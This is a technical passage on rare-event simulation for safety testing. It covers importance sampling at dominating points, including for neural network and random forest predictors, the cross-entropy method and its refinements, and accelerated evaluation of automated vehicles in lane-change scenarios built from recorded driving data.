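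Sampling around the design point corrects the first-order estimate. The proposal is a normal distribution centred at the design point u*, with identity covariance, and a sample u has weight exp(β²/2 − u*·u). In the example, the relative variance is about 3.8, so a 10% relative standard error takes about 380 runs, compared with 121,000 for naive Monte Carlo. With 4,000 runs, the relative standard error is about 3%, small enough to show that the first-order estimate is wrong.

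### When one point is enough

The curved example works well because its failure region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two failing points stays within the region. Let a be the failing point nearest the origin. Every other failing point x must then lie on or beyond the plane through a that is perpendicular to the line from the origin to a, so a·(x − a) ≥ 0. If some failing x lay on the near side of that plane, the line from a to x would contain points closer to the origin than a. Those points would also be failures because the region is convex, so a would not be the nearest one.

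On the far side of the plane, the weight is at most exp(−β²/2), so E[Y²] is at most exp(−β²/2) · P_F. The estimator is logarithmically efficient because P_F equals exp(−β²/2) up to factors that change much more slowly. For the normal tail at γ = 4, the bound on E[Y²]/P_F² is 10.6, and the actual value is 5.5.

If some failures lie on the near side of the plane, their weights have no such limit, and one point may not be enough. The solution is a set of dominating points, each of which is the most probable failure beyond the plane through it. Every failure must lie beyond at least one of these planes, and the set must be minimal, so that removing any point leaves some failure uncovered. Dominating points resemble the design points of separate failure modes, but a single connected failure region with several flat faces can have many dominating points.

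The proposal is then a mixture. To draw each run, the tester picks one of the r dominating points a₁, …, a_r at random and samples from the normal distribution centred there. For standard normal inputs and equal shares, the weight is

w(x) = r · exp(−|x|²/2) / Σ exp(−|x − aᵢ|²/2).

The sum includes all r points, regardless of which one the tester picked for that run. Every failure lies beyond at least one of the planes, so its weight is at most r · exp(−β²/2), where β is now the distance to the nearest point. Arief and colleagues give the general version, in which each component is an exponential tilt of p towards one dominating point. Covering every region raises the guaranteed limit on E[Y²] by a factor of r, for example a hundredfold with a hundred points. But if the tester leaves a point out, the estimate can look precise while omitting a whole failure mode.

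### Finding every point for a neural network

A gradient search finds one nearby failure and cannot show that there are no others. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, find all the dominating points when the failure score is itself the output of a trained model whose parameters the tester can read. The inputs are normal, and the procedure is as follows:

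1. Find the most probable input at which the model's output reaches γ, and add it to the list.
2. Exclude everything on or beyond the plane through that point.
3. Find the most probable failure in what is left, and add it too.
4. Repeat until no failure is left.

Each search is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers for such problems can prove that they have found the true optimum, so the list is complete when the procedure ends.

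To express a neural network in this form, Bai and colleagues use the fact that common networks consist of linear pieces. A rectified linear unit, the most common kind of artificial neuron, outputs y = max(v, 0) for an input v. If v always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, the following constraints have the same effect, with z equal to 0 or 1:

y ≥ v, y ≥ 0, y ≤ U·z, y ≤ v − L(1 − z).

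The constraints force y = v when z = 1 and y = 0 when z = 0. The number of variables and constraints grows in proportion to the number of neurons. A random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, needs variables that record which side of each split the input falls on and which leaf it reaches in each tree.

Bai and colleagues prove that the resulting mixture is logarithmically efficient for any piecewise linear model, provided that failure remains possible however high the threshold is set. A random forest cannot strictly meet that condition, because its finitely many possible outputs include a highest one. Their experiments make failure rarer by shrinking the variance of the inputs instead of raising the threshold.

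The first experiments used models with two inputs. One experiment, on a random forest with a single dominating point, compared a proposal centred on that point with one that spread its samples evenly over a square containing the failure region. As failures became rarer over the range tested, the relative standard deviation of a single run rose from about 2.5 to 5 for the centred proposal and from 5 to 40 for the even spread. For the rarest failures, the even spread therefore needed about 64 times as many runs for the same accuracy. When the failure region had two separate parts, the search found one point in each.

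A more realistic test used two classifiers that distinguish gamma rays from cosmic rays in telescope data with ten inputs per image. The test estimated how often small random noise changes the classification of an image that the model had classified correctly. The search found 53 dominating points for a random forest of ten trees and 217 for a neural network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. With 50,000 samples, the confidence intervals were narrow at every noise level. The search had continued until no failure mode was left, which matters because narrow intervals alone would not rule out a missed one.

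### Whether all the points are necessary

A network with 40 hidden neurons and ten inputs already has hundreds of dominating points, so a complete search soon becomes impractical. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, used a similar network to classify 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They added normal noise to one image and estimated how often the network misclassified it. Finding the first 100 dominating points took a week, and they stopped the search without knowing how many remained.

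The incomplete list was sufficient. With 100,000 samples each, proposals built on 1 to 41 points gave nearly the same estimates. The estimates also agreed with naive Monte Carlo at the noise levels where ten million plain samples produced a usable answer. Adding points tended to widen the confidence intervals.

A second example, in which a random walk of ten steps exceeds a given level, has ten dominating points. Its failure probability was about 9 × 10⁻⁸ in the rarest case, and each estimate used 10,000 samples. The proposal with one point gave 9.15 × 10⁻⁸ with a margin of 0.52 × 10⁻⁸, and the mixture of all ten gave 9.23 × 10⁻⁸ with a margin of 1.12 × 10⁻⁸, so the full mixture would need more than four times as many samples for the same precision. In the next-rarest case, however, the single-point proposal had a margin more than twice as wide as the one with two points. A few failures with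 unusually large weights would have this effect.

Bai and colleagues explain these results by questioning whether variance is the right criterion. A proposal centred on the nearest point gives an estimate with a huge variance because a run could land in a neglected region and receive an enormous weight, but this almost never happens in a test of moderate size. The estimate is then close to the probability of the region the proposal covers, so it is accurate if that region holds nearly all of P_F. They call an estimator probabilistically efficient if it is close to P_F with high probability at a moderate number of runs, whatever its variance. Under standard conditions, a proposal that uses only the most probable dominating point, or all the tied points if several are equally probable, meets this criterion as failures get rarer.

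The result applies in the limit, with a fixed and finite number of dominating points. At a given P_F, the neglected regions can still matter. If a system fails beyond a plane at distance 4 and also beyond a second plane at distance 4.5, leaving out the second loses about 10% of P_F. If there are twenty planes at distance 4.5, at right angles to one another and to the first, leaving them all out loses about two thirds. The pedestrian example had the same problem more severely. Bai and colleagues warn of underestimation and offer their criterion as a complement to the older ones. They consider it safer to use every dominating point when the tester can find them all.

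### Where learned controllers break the method

All these methods need a way to find which changes to the inputs move the failure score towards failure. If the tester can differentiate through the simulator and the controller, computing a gradient takes little more computation than a single run. If not, the tester has to estimate the gradient by changing each input slightly in turn. With d inputs, this takes d + 1 runs per step, which is three runs in the parabola example and 1,001 with a thousand inputs. Some systems have no useful gradient. For example, a score that only records whether the car crashed is flat almost everywhere, and if a tracker drops a pedestrian after the seventh missed detection, the outcome changes abruptly at that point.

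Image classifiers suit the method best, because their gradients take little compute and existing adversarial attacks can help find the design point. Such an attack looks for a very small change to an image that makes the classifier fail. If the input distribution is normal noise around the image, the smallest such change is the design point. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use attacks to guide the proposal and report accurate estimates for various models on MNIST and CIFAR10, two standard sets of small images. They acknowledge that the method depends on the strength of the attack and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs. Sampling around design points also works less well as the number of input dimensions grows, even when the attack succeeds.

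The mixed-integer approach needs no gradient, but it requires the complete formula, which a compiled program such as the ACAS X software does not provide. Even with an open network, the tester would have to encode the whole closed loop, in which the controller's output moves the car and so changes the sensor readings the controller receives next. Tyre forces and camera images are not piecewise linear, and each time step adds another copy of the network to the problem. Bai and colleagues note that the risk of a complete system depends on how it uses the predictor's output, often with further randomness, and treat the predictor alone as a first step.

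The input distribution can also cause problems. Transforming the inputs to independent normals requires the conditional distribution of each input given the earlier ones, which may be unavailable if p comes from recorded traffic or a simulator's built-in rules. Discrete inputs, such as the type of vehicle ahead, have no smooth transformation to normals. The transformation can also make a simple boundary complicated, which makes the first-order estimate less accurate and can increase the number of dominating points. A mixture of normals is easier to handle, because Bai and colleagues can run their search separately for each component.

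Arief and colleagues replace the missing formula with a learned approximation. They run the black-box system on a batch of conditions, train a neural network to separate failures from passes, then search the network for dominating points and build the mixture from them. The network could misclassify a failure region as safe. To prevent this, they assume that making any input more extreme never turns a failure into a pass, and they set the network's threshold so that it counts a condition as safe only if some passing run was at least as extreme in every input. The learned failure region then contains the true one, so its probability is an upper bound on P_F.

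The assumption is plausible for a simple braking test, where a shorter gap and a more slippery road both make a collision more likely. It is much less certain for a camera-based controller, which may detect a pedestrian in dim light but miss the same person in glare. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) argues that a method may have limited practical use if it yields only an upper bound, and only under certain conditions. The paper proposes a neural-network-based sampler for automated vehicles that needs 43 times fewer samples than naive Monte Carlo.

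## Fitting a proposal with the cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method builds a proposal from the failure scores of simulated runs, without a gradient or a formula for the system. The tester first chooses a family of densities q(x; θ) with parameters θ, such as all normal distributions of a given width. The method then looks for the θ that brings q(x; θ) closest to the zero-variance proposal q₀. It measures closeness by a quantity that can often be minimised with an explicit formula. Minimising the variance of the estimate would be more direct, but Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn point out in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* that this is generally not easy.

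### From a divergence to a weighted average

That quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q₀ to the proposal:

D = ∫ q₀(x) log[q₀(x)/q(x; θ)] dx.

D is zero when the two densities agree, and it is large when the proposal rarely produces conditions that are common among failures. Only the part −∫ q₀(x) log q(x; θ) dx, the cross-entropy, depends on θ. Since q₀ = I·p/P_F, minimising D is the same as maximising

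(1/P_F) ∫ I(x) p(x) log q(x; θ) dx.

The unknown P_F is a positive constant in front of the integral, so it does not affect which θ is best, and the tester can fit q to q₀ without knowing it. To estimate the integral, the tester can draw X₁, …, X_N from any density that satisfies the support condition and weight each run by w, the ratio of p to that density. The tester then chooses θ to maximise Σ I(Xᵢ) w(Xᵢ) log q(Xᵢ; θ), which is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting with each failure weighted by w.

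For an exponential family, the maximum has a simple form. Such a family consists of densities h(x) · exp(θ·t(x) − A(θ)), where t(x) is a list of statistics of x and A(θ) makes the density integrate to one. Normal, exponential and Poisson distributions belong to this class, as do distributions over a finite list of options. The gradient of log q with respect to θ is t(x) − ∇A(θ), and ∇A(θ) is the mean of t(X) under q(x; θ). Setting the weighted sum of gradients to zero gives

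mean of t(X) under q(x; θ) = Σ I(Xᵢ) w(Xᵢ) t(Xᵢ) / Σ I(Xᵢ) w(Xᵢ).

The best proposal thus has the same average statistics as the weighted failures. If the proposal is a normal distribution of fixed width, its new mean is the weighted mean of the failing conditions. If it chooses between discrete options, each option's new probability is its weighted share of the failures.

In the pedestrian example, the parameters are the probabilities of a miss at each of the 20 steps. The formula sets each one to the probability of a miss at that step given that the car fails to stop, which is 0.35 for the first 16 steps and 0.38 for the last four. The fit weights both failure modes by their probability, and the result is close to the proposal that used 0.35 at every step and needed only 790 runs.

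A small divergence does not guarantee a small variance. Jensen's inequality gives D ≤ log(1 + relative variance), so a good estimate requires a small D, but D can be small even when the variance is infinite. Take a standard normal input Z with failure at Z ≥ 4. The best normal proposal with variance 1 has mean 4.23 and gives D = 1.43. Fitting the proposal variance as well reduces it to 0.047 and lowers D to 0.38, but a proposal variance below one half makes the estimate's variance infinite. This does little practical harm here, because the proposal undersamples only the region beyond about 5, which holds 0.9% of P_F. For other failure regions, the undersampled part could be much larger.

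### The algorithm

The fitting formula cannot be used when the first sample contains no failures, because both sums are then zero. The cross-entropy method therefore starts with a looser definition of failure and tightens it in stages. The tester chooses a share ρ, a sample size N for each stage and a sample size n for the final estimate.

1. Choose θ₀ so that q(x; θ₀) is the input distribution p, and set t = 1.
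2. Draw N conditions from q(x; θₜ₋₁), run the simulator on each, and sort the runs by failure score.
3. Set the temporary level γₜ to the score that the worst share ρ of the runs reach. If this is above γ, use γ instead.
4. Give each run that reaches γₜ the weight p(x)/q(x; θₜ₋₁), and give the others zero.
5. Compute θₜ from the weighted moments of the runs that reach γₜ.
6. If γₜ < γ, add one to t and return to step 2.
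7. Otherwise, draw n fresh conditions from q(x; θₜ), and average I(x) · p(x)/q(x; θₜ) over them.

The weights in step 4 always refer back to p, not to the previous proposal. Each stage therefore targets p conditioned on S(x) ≥ γₜ, and errors in earlier fits affect only the level reached and the noise in the weights. Drawing a fresh sample in step 7 keeps the estimate unbiased, because the final proposal does not depend on the runs being averaged.

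For the normal tail at 4, let the family be normal distributions with variance 1 and let ρ = 0.1. With unlimited samples, γₜ is 1.282 above the current mean, and the new mean is E[Z | Z ≥ γₜ] = φ(γₜ)/(1 − Φ(γₜ)), where φ is the standard normal density.

| Stage | Current mean | Score reached by worst 10% | Level used | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.282 | 1.282 | 1.755 |
| 2 | 1.755 | 3.037 | 3.037 | 3.317 |
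| 3 | 3.317 | 4.599 | 4 | 4.226 |

In the second stage, a draw just above the level has a weight of about 0.023, and a draw of 4 has a weight of about 0.004. Without weights, the new mean would be 3.51. The final mean differs slightly from 4.12, the value that minimises the variance, but requires practically the same number of runs.

Kroese and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on a project with ten activities. The durations are independent and exponentially distributed with mean one, and the project takes as long as the longest of five chains of activities. They estimate the probability that it takes more than 20 time units. With 100,000 samples per stage and ρ = 0.1, the level rose from 7.05 to 11.09, 14.69, 17.87 and finally 20. The fitted proposal more than doubled the mean duration of nine activities but raised that of the eighth only to 1.2. The eighth activity belongs only to a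 chain of two, which is seldom the longest, so fitting the proposal from the scores identified which inputs matter.

A final million samples gave a probability of 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative standard error of 2%. Including the fitting stages, the estimate took 1.5 million runs. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 1.5 billion for the same accuracy.

Kim and Kochenderfer (2016) used the method to estimate collision risk for aircraft with collision-avoidance systems. Naive Monte Carlo needs about 590,000 simulated encounters to reach a relative standard error of 10% at the near-collision rate that Lee and colleagues quote for ACAS X. According to Corso and colleagues, Kim and Kochenderfer and several later studies of automated cars used distributions from exponential families so that each refit could be computed as a weighted average, without numerical optimisation.

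### Settings and signs of trouble

The share ρ controls the size of the steps. Kroese and colleagues put it between 0.01 and 0.1, and Corso and colleagues report values up to 0.2 in safety testing. In the tail example, ρ = 0.01 reaches the threshold in two stages and ρ = 0.3 takes five. A small ρ requires fewer stages but leaves few runs for each fit. With 1,000 runs and ρ = 0.01, only ten runs determine the proposal, and a single run with an unusually large weight can dominate the fit.

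The number of runs per stage must grow with the number of parameters. Kroese and colleagues suggest about 1,000 runs per stage and 100,000 for the final estimate, but another of their examples shows that even 10,000 per stage can be too few. They consider 80 independent events, each with probability 0.1, and estimate the probability that at least 48 happen. The best proposal raises every probability to 0.6. With 10,000 runs and ρ = 0.01, each stage fitted 80 parameters to about 100 weighted samples, and the fitted probabilities scattered widely around 0.6.

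A typical estimate was then 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with a stated relative error of 30%. The true value is 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸, so the estimate was too low by much more than its stated error. Kroese and colleagues report that raising the fitting sample to 100,000 improves the result considerably. They also used a Markov chain to sample approximately from q₀, so the fitting needed no weights. That gave 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸ with an error of 1%, but this version requires an explicit formula for S, which a black-box simulator does not provide.

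A tester can also reduce the number of parameters. Corso and colleagues mention a method by Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos (2012) that splits the inputs into groups and fits a piecewise uniform distribution to each. According to Beh and colleagues, normal proposals with a full covariance matrix perform well only up to about ten dimensions.

Many implementations add a step size α between 0 and 1, and set the new parameters to α times the fitted values plus (1 − α) times the old ones. This damps the noise from any single stage but requires more stages. With α = 0.5, the tail example takes five stages instead of three and stops with the proposal's mean at 3.73, short of the best value, so one or two extra refits at the final level are worthwhile.

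Stages can stall if the score records only whether the car crashed, because nearly all runs then tie at the same value. The tied runs all count as the worst share, and the weighted refit returns the input distribution. Fitting the width can also slow progress, because the proposal narrows as it moves. In the tail example, the levels become 1.28, 2.28, 3.03, 3.65 and 4, which takes two more stages than with a fixed width. In a small sample, the proposal can collapse because one run carries almost all the weight. The fitted spread then shrinks to nearly zero, and the next stage produces almost identical runs. Warning signs are a level that falls or stops rising, a spread that drops sharply from one stage to the next, and fitted parameters that change a lot when the tester repeats the procedure with a new random seed.

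A stall can also mean that the family has the wrong shape. Suppose the system fails when Z is above 4 or below −4. The weighted failures are symmetrical, so the best single normal distribution of width 1 has mean zero. That is the input distribution, so the level stays at 1.64 in every stage. A mixture of two normals solves this. To fit a mixture, the method divides each weighted run among the components according to how likely each is to have produced it, refits each component to its share, and repeats both steps until the fit stops changing. *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2018) recommends mixtures for engineering work partly because the component means often coincide with "hot spots" where the system tends to fail. But the tester has to choose the number of components before knowing how many failure modes there are, and the fit can still end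 up covering only one of them.

### A smooth failure indicator

The basic algorithm wastes most of its runs. A run just short of the temporary level contributes nothing to the fit, and, as *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (2020) notes, each estimation step uses only the share ρ. Iason Papaioannou, Sebastian Geyer and Daniel Straub published an improved version in 2019 that replaces the hard indicator I(x) during fitting with a smooth one:

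Φ((S(x) − γ)/σ).

With σ = 2 and γ = 4, a run with a score of 3 counts as 0.31 of a failure and a run with a score of 5 as 0.69. With σ = 0.2, the same runs count as almost zero and almost one. The smooth indicator equals the probability that the run would fail if the tester added normal noise of standard deviation σ to its score. A large σ therefore makes failure common, and reducing σ to zero restores the original definition of failure. In the tail example, the best mean is 0.98 for σ = 2, 2.21 for σ = 1, 3.42 for σ = 0.5 and 4.23 for σ = 0. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020) gives the logistic function as an alternative to Φ.

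In each stage, the method picks a new σ, smaller than the last, that brings the relative standard deviation of the weights Φ((S(x) − γ)/σ) · p(x)/q(x; θ) across the runs closest to a target. The target serves the same purpose as ρ. In the first stage, a target of 4 makes the weights about as uneven as a hard cut with ρ = 0.06. The method stops when the smooth indicator is close enough to the hard one, as measured by how much the ratio of hard to smooth indicator varies across the sample.

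Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, changed this version in two ways. They start with 20 mixture components and add a penalty to the fit that drives the shares of redundant components to zero, so the tester doesn't have to guess how many are needed. They also pair each component with a heavy-tailed one that points in the same direction from the origin but produces very distant samples much more often. In the first stage, all samples come from the heavy-tailed components, to find remote failures. As σ shrinks, sampling shifts to the original, light-tailed components, which produce almost all of the final sample. The heavy tails therefore help the search but do little to limit the weights in the final estimate.

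They tested both versions on five problems, repeating each test 50 times and normally using 1,000 samples per stage. The table gives the error of the average estimate for the rarest case of each problem, with the relative standard deviation of a single estimate in brackets.

| Test problem | Safe version | Smooth version, fewer components | Smooth version, more components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four failure regions, 2 inputs | 1.5% (9%) | 2 components: 3.7% (12%) | 4 components: 57.8% (100%) |
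| Three failure regions, 2 inputs | 8.4% (15%) | 3 components: 24.2% (7%) | 6 components: 30.9% (32%) |
| Vibrating structure, 10 inputs | 0.01% (16%) | 1 component: 2.8% (18%) | 3 components: 9.9% (40%) |
| Two opposite failure regions, 2 inputs | 0.01% (6%) | 2 components: 22.7% (32%) | 5 components: 23.5% (33%) |
| Heat conduction, 10 inputs | 0.6% (4%) | 1 component: 1.3% (4%) | 3 components: 9.2% (30%) |

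The safe version's advantage is clearest where there are several failure regions. With two opposite regions and a failure probability of 8 × 10⁻¹¹, the smooth version was 23% off on average even with the correct number of components, and it took an average of 6.4 stages, compared with 3.9 for the safe version. On the vibrating structure with one component, a standard deviation of 16% leaves an uncertainty of about 2% in an average of 50 estimates, so an error of 0.01% is largely luck and does not show higher accuracy than an error of 2.8%. The safe version did take fewer stages there, 5.5 compared with 8.1.

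The three-region problem shows that a repeatable estimate can be inaccurate. With three components, the smooth version had the smallest spread of all, 7%, but an error of 24%, because it did not identify the third region from its samples. Gao and Karniadakis tested problems with up to 20 inputs and acknowledge that heavy tails help little in high dimensions. None of their test problems involves a learned system.

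### Estimating and optimising

Engineers also use the cross-entropy method as an optimiser to find the single x with the highest score, and much software under that name does only this. The optimiser samples, keeps the highest-scoring runs and refits as before, but it omits the weights and has no fixed threshold. The proposal keeps moving towards higher scores and usually narrows to a point. In safety testing, this optimisation is a form of falsification.

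A proposal from the optimiser is a poor starting point for estimation. In the tail example, omitting the weights raises the mean by 1.755 in every stage, so it reaches 7.02 after four stages. Correctly weighted fresh samples from this proposal still give an unbiased estimate, but a 10% relative standard error takes about 38,000 runs instead of 450 because the proposal's centre is too far out. If the optimiser has also shrunk the width, most samples come from a tiny part of the failure region, and the estimate will usually be far too low.

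### What the convergence theory covers

The final estimate is unbiased for any fitted θ that meets the support condition, so the theory only has to establish whether the stages reach γ and how good the resulting proposal is. On the first point, Kroese and colleagues cite a guarantee that an idealised algorithm with exact levels and exact fits terminates if ρ is small enough and certain technical conditions hold. Tito Homem-de-Mello (2007) studied a practical version that adjusts ρ and the sample size when the level fails to rise, and gave conditions under which it reaches γ after finitely many stages.

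The quality of the proposal is harder to guarantee, because θ comes from random samples. Two testers who follow the same procedure get different proposals, and so different relative variances. Bruno Tuffin and Ad Ridder (2012) argued that bounded relative error does not suit such methods, because it assumes a fixed proposal. They defined a probabilistic version, which requires the relative error to stay bounded with a given probability as failures get rarer, and derived sufficient conditions for it. Checking such conditions requires knowing how the failure happens, which the tester of a black box does not know. Beh and colleagues write that almost nothing is known about importance sampling when the number of dimensions grows while P_F tends to zero.

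Even the guarantee of termination can be of no practical use if the family does not suit the problem. In the example with failures above 4 and below −4, a single normal distribution of fixed width reaches the threshold only if ρ is no larger than P_F, about 6 × 10⁻⁵. With ρ that small, the first stage needs enough runs to find failures by naive Monte Carlo.

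## Building the test from recorded driving: the lane-change studies

The methods described so far take the input distribution p as given. For road traffic, the tester has to fit p to naturalistic driving data, and any error in the fit carries over to the estimated crash rate. A series of studies has examined cars cutting in ahead of an automated vehicle. An early one, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios based on Importance Sampling Techniques* by Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), used the cross-entropy method to choose the proposal distribution. The researchers had tuned the proposal by hand in a 2015 paper.

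### From recordings to an input distribution

The recordings come from 98 cars in the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a University of Michigan project in Ann Arbor. Each car carried a camera system that tracked lane markings and measured the gap to other vehicles, with an error of about 5% at 45 metres. Zhao and colleagues counted a lane change when the centre line of another vehicle crossed the lane marking ahead of one of these cars. They kept cases where both vehicles were travelling at 2 to 40 metres per second and the gap was between 0.1 and 75 metres, which left 403,581 lane changes. They built the model from only the 173,692 in which the gap was shrinking.

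Three numbers describe each lane change at the moment of crossing: the speed v of the vehicle cutting in, the gap R, and the time to collision T, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A gap of 20 metres that closes at 5 metres per second gives T = 4 seconds. Danger lies at small values of R and T, so the researchers modelled 1/R and 1/T, which puts the dangerous cases in the upper tail. They fitted the three variables as follows:

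- **Speed v:** the recorded values themselves.
- **1/R:** a Pareto distribution, which has a heavy tail. They chose it from 17 types using the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters.
- **1/T:** an exponential distribution whose mean falls as speed rises.

The model treats the gap R and the time to collision T as independent at a given speed v, because the recorded distribution of T hardly changed with R. To generate a test, the simulator draws v, 1/R and 1/T. The vehicle cutting in holds speed v throughout, and the automated vehicle starts at v + R/T, where R/T is the closing speed.

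### The simulated car and the proposal

A hand-written program, not a learned system, controlled the vehicle under test. Its cruise control keeps a set time gap to the vehicle ahead. When T falls below a threshold that depends on speed, emergency braking takes over and aims for a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared. The braking is modelled on that of a 2011 Volvo V60, but Zhao and colleagues warn that it may not represent the real system well. A neural controller could replace the program.

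The study estimated the rates of three events. A conflict occurs when the gap falls below 30 feet, and a crash when it reaches zero. For injuries, each crash counts as the probability that it causes at least a moderate injury,

1/(1 + exp(6.69 − 0.1Δv)),

where Δv is the impact speed in kilometres per hour. This is about 2% at 30 km/h and 33% at 60 km/h. Putting this probability in place of I(x) in the weighted average gives the injury rate.

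The proposal kept the original distribution of v and tilted the exponential distribution of 1/T, which changed its mean. Tilting does not work for a Pareto distribution, so the proposal for 1/R was a tilted exponential approximation to it. The cross-entropy method then chose the two means separately for low, medium and high speeds. For conflicts, only the distribution of the gap changed much, because the gap defines a conflict. For crashes, the distribution of T changed most, because T triggers the emergency brake.

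This design has two weak points. First, an exponential proposal rarely produces the very short gaps that a Pareto tail allows, so a crash at such a gap can have a very large weight. The lower limit of 0.1 metres keeps the variance finite but not necessarily small. Second, the fitting stages used the real event instead of a series of easier ones. Each stage for crashes had 500 runs, and only about one in 300 batches of that size drawn from the input distribution would include a crash. The search therefore needs a starting proposal that already makes crashes common.

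### The estimated rates and the acceleration factor

Each test stopped when the half-width of an 80% confidence interval fell below 20% of the estimate. This corresponds to a relative standard error of about 16%, which naive Monte Carlo reaches after about 41 failures. Zhao and colleagues plot the rates without printing them, but dividing 41 by the number of naive runs gives approximate values. Zhao's dissertation, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2016), reports 5,900 naive runs for conflicts and 6.13 million for crashes. The conflict probability is therefore about 0.7% per closing lane change, and the crash probability is about 6.7 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 150,000. The injury rate must be lower than the crash rate because each crash counts for less than one injury.

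The study measured acceleration in miles:

| Event | Real miles that naive testing would need | Miles simulated with importance sampling | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

The first column of miles is the number of naive runs multiplied by 7.64, since the recorded cars met one closing lane change every 7.64 miles. The second counts only the distance driven during the simulated lane changes, which averaged about 0.07 miles each in the crash test. Skipping the driving between lane changes therefore cuts the miles per run by a factor of about 110. Naive Monte Carlo gets the same reduction if it simulates only lane changes.

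Importance sampling alone reduced the number of runs for crashes from 6.13 million to 57,700, a factor of 106. For conflicts, it reduced the number from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16, and skipping miles contributed a further factor of 170.

These figures leave out the runs used to fit the proposal. For conflicts, ten stages of 100 runs add 1,000 runs, or 3,000 if each speed range needed its own fit. When these are included, naive Monte Carlo needs only two to four times as many runs as importance sampling.

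In a white paper for a wider audience, Zhao and Peng (2017) put the reduction at 300 to 100,000 times, so that 1,000 test miles could be equivalent to 300,000 to 100 million miles of real driving. This equivalence applies only to the event the tester chose the proposal for. In the dissertation, Zhao first tuned a proposal for crashes by hand, which needed 114,000 runs, about twice as many as the cross-entropy version. When Zhao applied the same proposal to conflicts, it had not reached the required accuracy after 100,000 runs, although naive Monte Carlo needed only 5,900.

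### What "unbiased" means with a fitted distribution

Zhao and colleagues checked their results by also running naive Monte Carlo, and the two estimates converged. This confirms that the weights were correct, but not that the estimated crash rate holds on real roads, because both methods used the same fitted distribution.

Write p̂ for the fitted density and p for the true one. With weights p̂/q, the expected value of the estimate is

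∫ I(x) p̂(x) dx,

which equals P_F only if the fit gives the failure region the right total probability. Dividing this integral by P_F gives the average of p̂(x)/p(x) over true failures. If the fit makes crash conditions five times too common, the estimate will be five times too high, however many runs the tester adds. Errors elsewhere in the distribution have no direct effect.

The recordings are scarcest in the failure region. At a crash probability of 6.7 × 10⁻⁶, we would expect only about one of the 173,692 recorded lane changes to be severe enough to make the simulated car crash. The crash estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how the fitted curves extend beyond the data. The probability of a conflict is much higher, at 0.7%, so about 1,200 of the recorded lane changes should lead to one. A tester could therefore estimate the conflict rate by replaying the recordings in the simulator,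 without fitting any distribution.

Accident statistics provide a rough check on the estimate, which implies one crash per 1.1 million miles. Zhao and colleagues cite 240,000 to 610,000 reported lane-change crashes a year in the United States, where vehicles travelled 2.99 trillion miles in 2013. That is one reported crash per 5 to 12 million miles. Even if half of all crashes go unreported, the simulated car crashed at least twice as often as human drivers do. Either the car reacts worse than human drivers, or the fitted distribution contains too many dangerous lane changes.

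### What later studies changed

In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, a successor to the 2016 study, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) point out that when a single curve is fitted to all the data, ordinary driving dominates the fit and the error in the tail can be large. They divided the range of each variable into pieces and fitted a separate distribution to each, so that only tail data determined the shape of the tail. They weighted each piece by the share of recordings that fell in it. The model had 18 parameters instead of 4.

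They also improved the search for a proposal by starting with a looser definition of a crash, one that counted any run where the gap or the time to collision fell below a threshold, and then lowering the thresholds in stages. They suggest giving each piece a minimum share of the proposal, such as 1%, because a share of zero would break the support condition.

The estimated crash probability was 7.4 × 10⁻⁷, about one-ninth of the value implied by the 2016 study, although both studies used the same recordings. Changes in the simulated car may explain part of the difference. The final estimate took 7,840 runs on average, compared with 55 million for naive Monte Carlo, a ratio of 7,000. Including the 24,000 runs of the search reduces the ratio to about 1,700.

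In *An Accelerated Testing Approach for Automated Vehicles with Background Traffic Described by Joint Distributions*, Huang, Lam and Zhao (2017) dropped the assumption that the gap and the time to collision are independent. They fitted a mixture of nine normal distributions jointly to v, 1/R and 1/T. Because the cross-entropy method would need many samples to fit so many parameters, they built the proposal from dominating points. They assumed that if a lane change leads to a crash, one with a smaller speed, gap and time to collision does too. They give a crash probability of about 1.15 × 10⁻⁶, but their 95% interval, from 1.02 to 1.97 × 10⁻⁶, is centred on 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The method needed about 1/25 as many runs as naive Monte Carlo.

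In *A Versatile Approach to Evaluating and Testing Automated Vehicles based on Kernel Methods*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) introduced kernel methods to the series as a way to choose the proposal. They took a mixture of normals as the given traffic model and ran the simulator on a grid of 20,000 lane changes. They then added the squares and products of the three inputs as extra variables and trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups, to separate crashes from safe runs. A flat boundary in the larger space is curved in the original one, so it can follow a failure region that isn't convex. They placed the proposal at dominating points on this boundary. They quote 12 billion runs for naive sampling, which implies a crash probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

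| Input distribution | Crash probability per lane change | Reduction in runs, without the search |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Pareto and exponential fits | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 106 times |
| Separate piecewise fits | 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 7,000 times |
| Joint mixture of nine normals | 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ | 25 times |
| Given mixture of normals, kernel-based proposal | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 60,000 times |

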